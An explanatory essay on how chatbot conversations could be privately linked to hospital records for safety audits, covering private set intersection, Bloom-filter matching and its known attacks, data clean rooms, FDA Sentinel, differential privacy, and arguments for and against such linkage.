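A grader can judge the answer about the sore calf without knowing who the woman is. To find out whether she reached a hospital, the auditor needs an identifier that still points to her weeks later, such as an email address, and a second sensitive source, such as hospital records. Someone also has to keep the means of linking the two until the outcome has had time to happen. Linking makes a theft more harmful, because the thief could read her private questions next to her diagnoses, while anonymous transcripts might never be traced to her.

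Organisations that link data usually limit this danger by dividing the work. Christen, Schnell and Vidanage (2025), in *Information Leakage in Data Linkage*, separate the details that identify a person, such as name and date of birth, from the payload, which is the information researchers want to study. For chats, the division could look like this:

| Who | What they receive | What they don't receive |
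|---|---|---|
| Linkage unit | Names and birth dates from both organisations | Chats, grades and diagnoses |
| Data merger | Grades, diagnoses and a list of which records match | Names |
| Approved researcher | The merged file | Names |

Christen and colleagues ask what a curious employee could learn from this arrangement without breaking into anything. The linkage unit sees who appears on both lists, which is revealing if one list comes from a psychiatric clinic. If the linkage unit and the data merger combined their data, they could put the names back on the merged file. Several techniques aim to keep names from these parties too, or to avoid creating a merged file.

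### Counting the overlap between two lists

Private set intersection lets two organisations compare lists without showing them to each other. Suppose an AI company lists the users who received a dangerous answer. A hospital group lists its patients and puts a 1 beside those it admitted in the following month and a 0 beside the rest. One version of the method works like this:

1. The company converts each email address into a number by a public rule, raises the number to a secret power *a*, shuffles the results and sends them to the hospital.
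2. The hospital raises these numbers to its own secret power *b*, shuffles them again and returns them.
3. The hospital also raises its own patients' numbers to the power *b* and sends them to the company, each with its 1 or 0 in encrypted form.
4. The company raises the patients' numbers to the power *a* and looks for matches with the numbers from step 2.
5. The company adds up the encrypted values of the matches, which this kind of encryption allows, and the hospital decrypts the total.

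The matching works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

If *x* is 2, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, both sides equal 32,768. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division, so that neither party can work back to the email address.

The two organisations might learn that 4,000 people are on both lists and that the hospital admitted 12 of them. They could then repeat the count for users who received a good answer. Google has used this method for years to measure advertising, as Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe in *On Deploying Secure Computing*. One company knows who saw an advert and the other knows who bought the product. They learn only how many people did both and how much those people spent. Each pair of companies typically ran the method about 1,000 times a day, with around 100,000 entries per list. A run of that size cost less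 than a tenth of a cent. Ion and colleagues also suggest medical uses, such as finding the average blood pressure of patients who take a particular drug.

The method hides the names but reveals the size of the overlap. *AnonPSI* (2023) warns that this number can expose whether a particular person is in the overlap, especially when it is small. For example, if the company repeated the count with one more user, a rise from 12 to 13 would reveal that the hospital had admitted that user. The two sides could agree to withhold small counts. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes adding dummy entries to both lists, so that the visible overlap exceeds the real one by a random amount.

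Google's version also assumes that both sides follow the steps honestly and already use the same identifiers. A shop may well have the woman's email address, but a hospital may know her only by her name and date of birth, and either may have misspelt her name.

### Matching on scrambled names

Organisations often disguise an identifier with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of meaningless characters. The same phone number always produces the same string, so two organisations can compare strings instead of numbers. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warns that hashes can still identify people. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that made a billion guesses a second could hash them all in ten seconds and see which one matched. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not anyone who has the key.

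Changing a single letter also changes the whole hash, so a spelling mistake breaks the match. An illustration by Christen and colleagues links a John Eliott in one database to a Jon Elliott in another. To match such names, many health researchers use a Bloom filter:

1. Start with a row of zeros.
2. Cut the name into overlapping pairs of letters. "Eliott" gives el, li, io, ot and tt.
3. For each pair, use hash functions to pick a few positions in the row and change them to 1.
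4. Compare the rows. Names that share most of their letter pairs will share most of their 1s.

Similarity = 2 × letter pairs in common ÷ total letter pairs in both names

"Eliott" has five pairs and "Elliott" has six, with five in common, so their similarity is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. The software can estimate this from the rows without access to the letters.

The resemblance between rows also helps an attacker. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) lists the main kinds of attack:

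| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The commonest row in a British list probably stands for Smith |
| Pattern mining | Positions that repeatedly turn to 1 together probably belong to one letter pair |
| Graph | The attacker compares the similarities among scrambled records with those among names in a known list |

One defence puts all of a person's identifiers into a single row, which can make matching less accurate. Kroll and Steinmetzer (2014) broke this version too, in *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records*. Their software found the patterns that stood for letter pairs, matched each pattern to its pair, and used lists of common names to rebuild the original details. A later defence cuts the row in half, lays one half over the other, and records a 1 only where they differ.

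*Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) tested a graph attack on four ways of scrambling records, and Bloom filters protected them least overall. The attacker had the same data and settings as the organisations, so a real attacker would probably do worse. But *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), which examines the choices facing the Australian Bureau of Statistics, concludes that Bloom filters are useful for comparing sets but don't protect privacy on their own.

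Software that tolerates misspellings will sometimes link records from two different people, so the woman's chat might be matched to a stranger's hospital stay. If a tenth of the links were wrong and pointed to random people, a true difference of one percentage point between two groups would show up as about 0.9 points.

Even perfect scrambling protects only the identifiers, and the payload can still reveal who people are. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), one ChatGPT user described sharing her detailed work history to get help with her résumé. Scrambling her email address would do little to hide her identity if the file also contained that chat. A safer payload for an audit is a grade, a topic and a date.

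### How OpenAI linked ChatGPT use to jobs

A data clean room is a secure computing environment where software can analyse two organisations' data together, while neither organisation can view or export the other's records. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used one to study how people in different occupations use the chatbot:

1. They took a sample of about 130,000 users of ChatGPT's consumer plans. They left out anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training, anyone who gave their age as under 18, and deactivated or banned accounts.
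2. Software removed personal details from the messages, and a language model sorted them into categories, such as whether a message was for work.
3. An outside partner gathered employment data from publicly available sources. The data covered each person's industry, occupation, seniority, company size and highest degree.
4. Before running any query on the employment data, the researchers needed approval from a committee of six co-authors and then from the partner.
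5. The partner approved only queries whose results covered groups of at least 100 users.
6. The partner deleted the employment data when the study ended.

| | Text of messages | Categories of messages | One person's job details | Results for groups of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside partner | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the sample had included 99 anaesthetists, the researchers would have had to suppress that group or merge it into a broader one, such as medical professionals. Even with this restriction, the results showed that educated users and those in highly paid professions were substantially more likely to use ChatGPT for work. Chatterji and colleagues caution that the sample may not represent all users, because employment data existed for only some of them.

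The committee was not independent. Six of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, so at least five of the committee's members worked with the company whose product they were studying. The partner's approval was the stronger safeguard. The clean room also did not limit what OpenAI could do with the chats it stores. Anthropic's Clio has a similar limitation. Tamkin and colleagues note that a small number of authorised staff can open individual records.

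*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) also links OpenAI's data to other records, without using individual outcomes. It matches public companies' total use of ChatGPT Enterprise to their financial accounts. An auditor could similarly compare clinics that use a chatbot with clinics that don't, but would miss people who ask about their symptoms at home.

### Whether the design would work for health

Much of the design would carry over. The AI company could put only grades, topics and dates into the clean room, and hospitals could add diagnoses and dates. The software could then check whether an illness began after the conversation.

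The minimum group size would be a problem. In the previous section's invented trial, with 235,000 people in each group, about 24 people came to harm in one group and 47 in the other. A rule that suppressed every count below 100 would hide both counts. The trial would need more than a million people per group before the smaller count was likely to reach 100.

A looser rule could require at least 100 people in the group but allow any number of harmed people within it. This would allow the result to be released, but someone could still subtract one result from another. Suppose one query shows that 131 of the 1,412 users in a county who asked about chest pain were admitted to hospital. A second query excludes anyone over 100 years old and shows 130 admissions among 1,411 users. Both results satisfy even the stricter rule, but together they reveal that the one user over 100 in the group was admitted.

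Medical records are also more sensitive than the employment data, which came from public sources. They are confidential, so hospitals would need patients' consent or some other legal basis to share them. Letting OpenAI train on their messages doesn't mean users have agreed to have those messages linked to their medical history.

Auditors in a clean room also couldn't examine individual cases. If 12 people went into hospital after a dangerous answer, the auditor couldn't read their conversations to see whether the chatbot had told them to wait. The results could show that one kind of answer preceded harm more often than another, but reviewing cases one by one, as the doctors in the Harvard study did, would require separate permission.

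### How Sentinel monitors drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors drug safety without collecting most of the data. Its Sentinel system relies on insurers and other health organisations, which keep their own records. The process, as described by FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* and Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security*, is as follows:

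1. Each organisation converts its records to a common format.
2. An operations centre writes a query, for example to count the people who took a drug and then had a stroke.
3. Each organisation runs the query behind its own firewall and decides whether to return the result.
4. The centre receives results without names, addresses or phone numbers, and the FDA reviews the combined figures.

Sentinel is large enough to study rare side effects. Sentinel Initiative counts 138.7 million people with medical and drug coverage whose records are still growing. If two million of them took a drug that injured one person in 100,000, Sentinel would contain about 20 cases, while an insurer with 50,000 of those patients would probably have none.

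Individual records sometimes leave the organisations that hold them. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* reports that any patient-level data shared through Sentinel is fully anonymised and restricted to essential information. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers* describes a trial that used Sentinel's data format and in which two insurers sent de-identified individual records to a medical school for analysis.

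Sentinel's main method would not work directly for chatbots. An insurer that pays for both a prescription and a hospital stay can count the patients who had both. *Distributed Statistical Analyses* calls this a horizontal partition, because each organisation has all the relevant data on its own group of people. With chatbots the partition is vertical, because the AI company knows what the chatbot said and the insurer knows who fell ill. If the company reported 1,000 dangerous answers and the insurer reported 500 blood clots, anywhere from 0 to 500 of the patients could have received one of those answers.

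Statisticians have developed ways to analyse data without pooling it when organisations hold different variables about the same people. *Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis of Vertically Partitioned Data Facilitated by PopMedNet* and *VALORIS* present regression methods that could relate grades to illness while adjusting for age and earlier health. But the organisations would still need private matching first, to establish which of their records describe the same person.

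### Adding noise to small counts

Differential privacy protects against the kind of subtraction that exposed the centenarian. Before publishing a count, software adds a random number to it. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the size of this noise, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The noise guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718.

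Suppose someone knows everything in the data except whether one patient is in the count, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she is. Seeing the published figure can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7% if ε is 1, or about 1.1% if ε is 0.1.

For a count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is:

Standard deviation = √2 ÷ ε

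This gives about 1.4 when ε is 1 and 14 when ε is 0.1. The noise is the same size whether the true count is 12 or 1,200, so it does the most damage to counts of rare harms:

| True count | Noise relative to the count, ε = 1 | Noise relative to the count, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12% | 118% |
| 120 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

With ε at 1, a true count of 12 will come out between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time. With ε at 0.1, that range is −18 to 42, and 15% of the time a true count of zero would come out as 12 or more, so the auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had been harmed.

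Chance makes rare counts vary even without added noise. If a chatbot harms 12 people a year on average, the yearly count will typically differ from 12 by three or four, and noise of 1.4 adds little to that. In the trial with 235,000 people per group, an ε of 1 would raise the number needed to about 248,000, and an ε of 0.1 would raise it to roughly 690,000. A large company could find enough users even for the stricter setting.

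Choosing ε is harder than the programming, because the choice trades each patient's privacy against the chance of noticing a danger to other users. *HasTEE* (2023) demonstrates, in roughly 200 lines of code, a clean room that adds Laplace noise to counts, such as the number of people with salaries in a given range.

### Asking the same data many questions

Every further question weakens the guarantee. If someone could ask for the same count 100 times at an ε of 1, with fresh noise each time, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14 and would give away the true count. In the worst case, the values of ε add up:

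Total ε = ε of question 1 + ε of question 2 + …

Ten questions, each at an ε of 1, have a total ε of 10, which allows the probability of a set of results to change by a factor of about 22,000. To keep the total at 1, the auditor would have to ask each question at an ε of 0.1, and the noise would again hide a true count of 12. More refined accounting can make the total grow more slowly when there are many questions, but it still grows.

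An auditor usually has many questions. They might want to count strokes, clots and overdoses separately for each version of the chatbot, then repeat the analysis after correcting a grading error. They can break down one count by age without using up more of the total, provided each person belongs to only one age group. However, splitting 12 cases among six age groups leaves about two in each, and the noise in each count is 1.4. The auditor should therefore choose a few important comparisons in advance.

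### Less intrusive ways to follow people up

The alternatives to large-scale linkage involve fewer people, all of whom agree to take part. Besides the later question and the small panel discussed earlier, users could connect their own health records to the chatbot and let researchers study the records and the conversations.

The table compares these with a large linkage that publishes only noisy totals. The sizes are invented. The last column assumes that half the people used one version of the chatbot and half used another. It gives the rarest harm for which a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

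| Design | People with results | Intrusion | Main bias | Rarest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One later question | 300,000 | One more answer from each person | The people worst affected may not reply | 1 in 6,400 |
| Connected health records | 50,000 | Chats and medical records in the same place | Users who connect records may be sicker or more careful | 1 in 1,100 |
| Small panel | 1,000 | Chats and repeated surveys | Some kinds of user drop out more often | 1 in 23 |
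| Linkage with noisy totals (ε = 1) | 10 million | Matching of everyone, perhaps without asking them | Wrong links, and harm that never reached a record | 1 in 200,000 |

The single question gets the most information relative to its intrusion, though it can't count deaths. Connected records would show a hospital stay that the user never mentioned, but they would also give one company both a person's chats and their medical history. For each person, that is arguably more intrusive than private matching, in which neither organisation sees the other's data.

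A panel is far too small for rare harms, but researchers can ask participants why they followed an answer, which no hospital record contains.

An auditor could combine these designs to limit the most intrusive step to a few people. Suppose 300,000 people answer the later question and 300 of them report an unexpected hospital stay. The auditor could ask only those 300 for permission to read their conversations and check their medical records. This would miss people who died or didn't reply, so it couldn't give a reliable rate, but it would provide cases with both a transcript and a confirmed outcome.

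### Drug safety as a precedent

Supporters of linkage can argue that health researchers already do this on a large scale. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* compared blood-thinning drugs using insurance records from five Sentinel partners. The study did not need patients' consent because the records carried no direct identifiers and the FDA ran it as public health surveillance. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024) describes a network that links medical records to insurance claims, and its commercial part alone covers 21 million people. Google matches lists privately to find out whether adverts sell products. If that is acceptable, it is hard to object to using the same method to find out whether a chatbot's advice puts people in hospital. Refusing to link also harms people, since a dangerous pattern could continue unnoticed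 for years.

Opponents can reply that chats reveal much more than insurance claims. A claim consists mostly of codes, dates and payments. A chat may contain a fear that someone hasn't told their doctor or partner, along with details about relatives who never consented. Removing names doesn't make chats safe, because a woman who mentions that she is having fertility treatment and is the only vet on her island can still be identified. The attack on Clio described earlier extracted medical details even from summaries.

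Some people interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* already avoided certain tasks or edited their text because of privacy concerns. If users knew that a company could match their chats to hospital records, more of them might leave out symptoms or stop asking, and the AI could give them worse answers. Courts, insurers or governments might also want to use a working link for other purposes.

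These objections are strong enough to rule out routinely storing chats beside medical records. They are weaker against a system in which the company contributes only a grade under a masked identifier and a public body publishes a few totals with noise added. But a list of people who asked about suicide is sensitive even without any text, and outsiders would have to trust the company's grades unless someone independent could check a sample of transcripts.

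Sentinel is also a weaker precedent for who should authorize linkage than for how to do it. It grew out of a 2007 law that required the FDA to monitor drugs already on the market, so legislators had settled who was responsible for the monitoring and what it was for. Private matching and noise can limit what linking chats exposes, but someone with similar authority would still have to decide who may ask the questions and how much privacy loss to accept for each answer.
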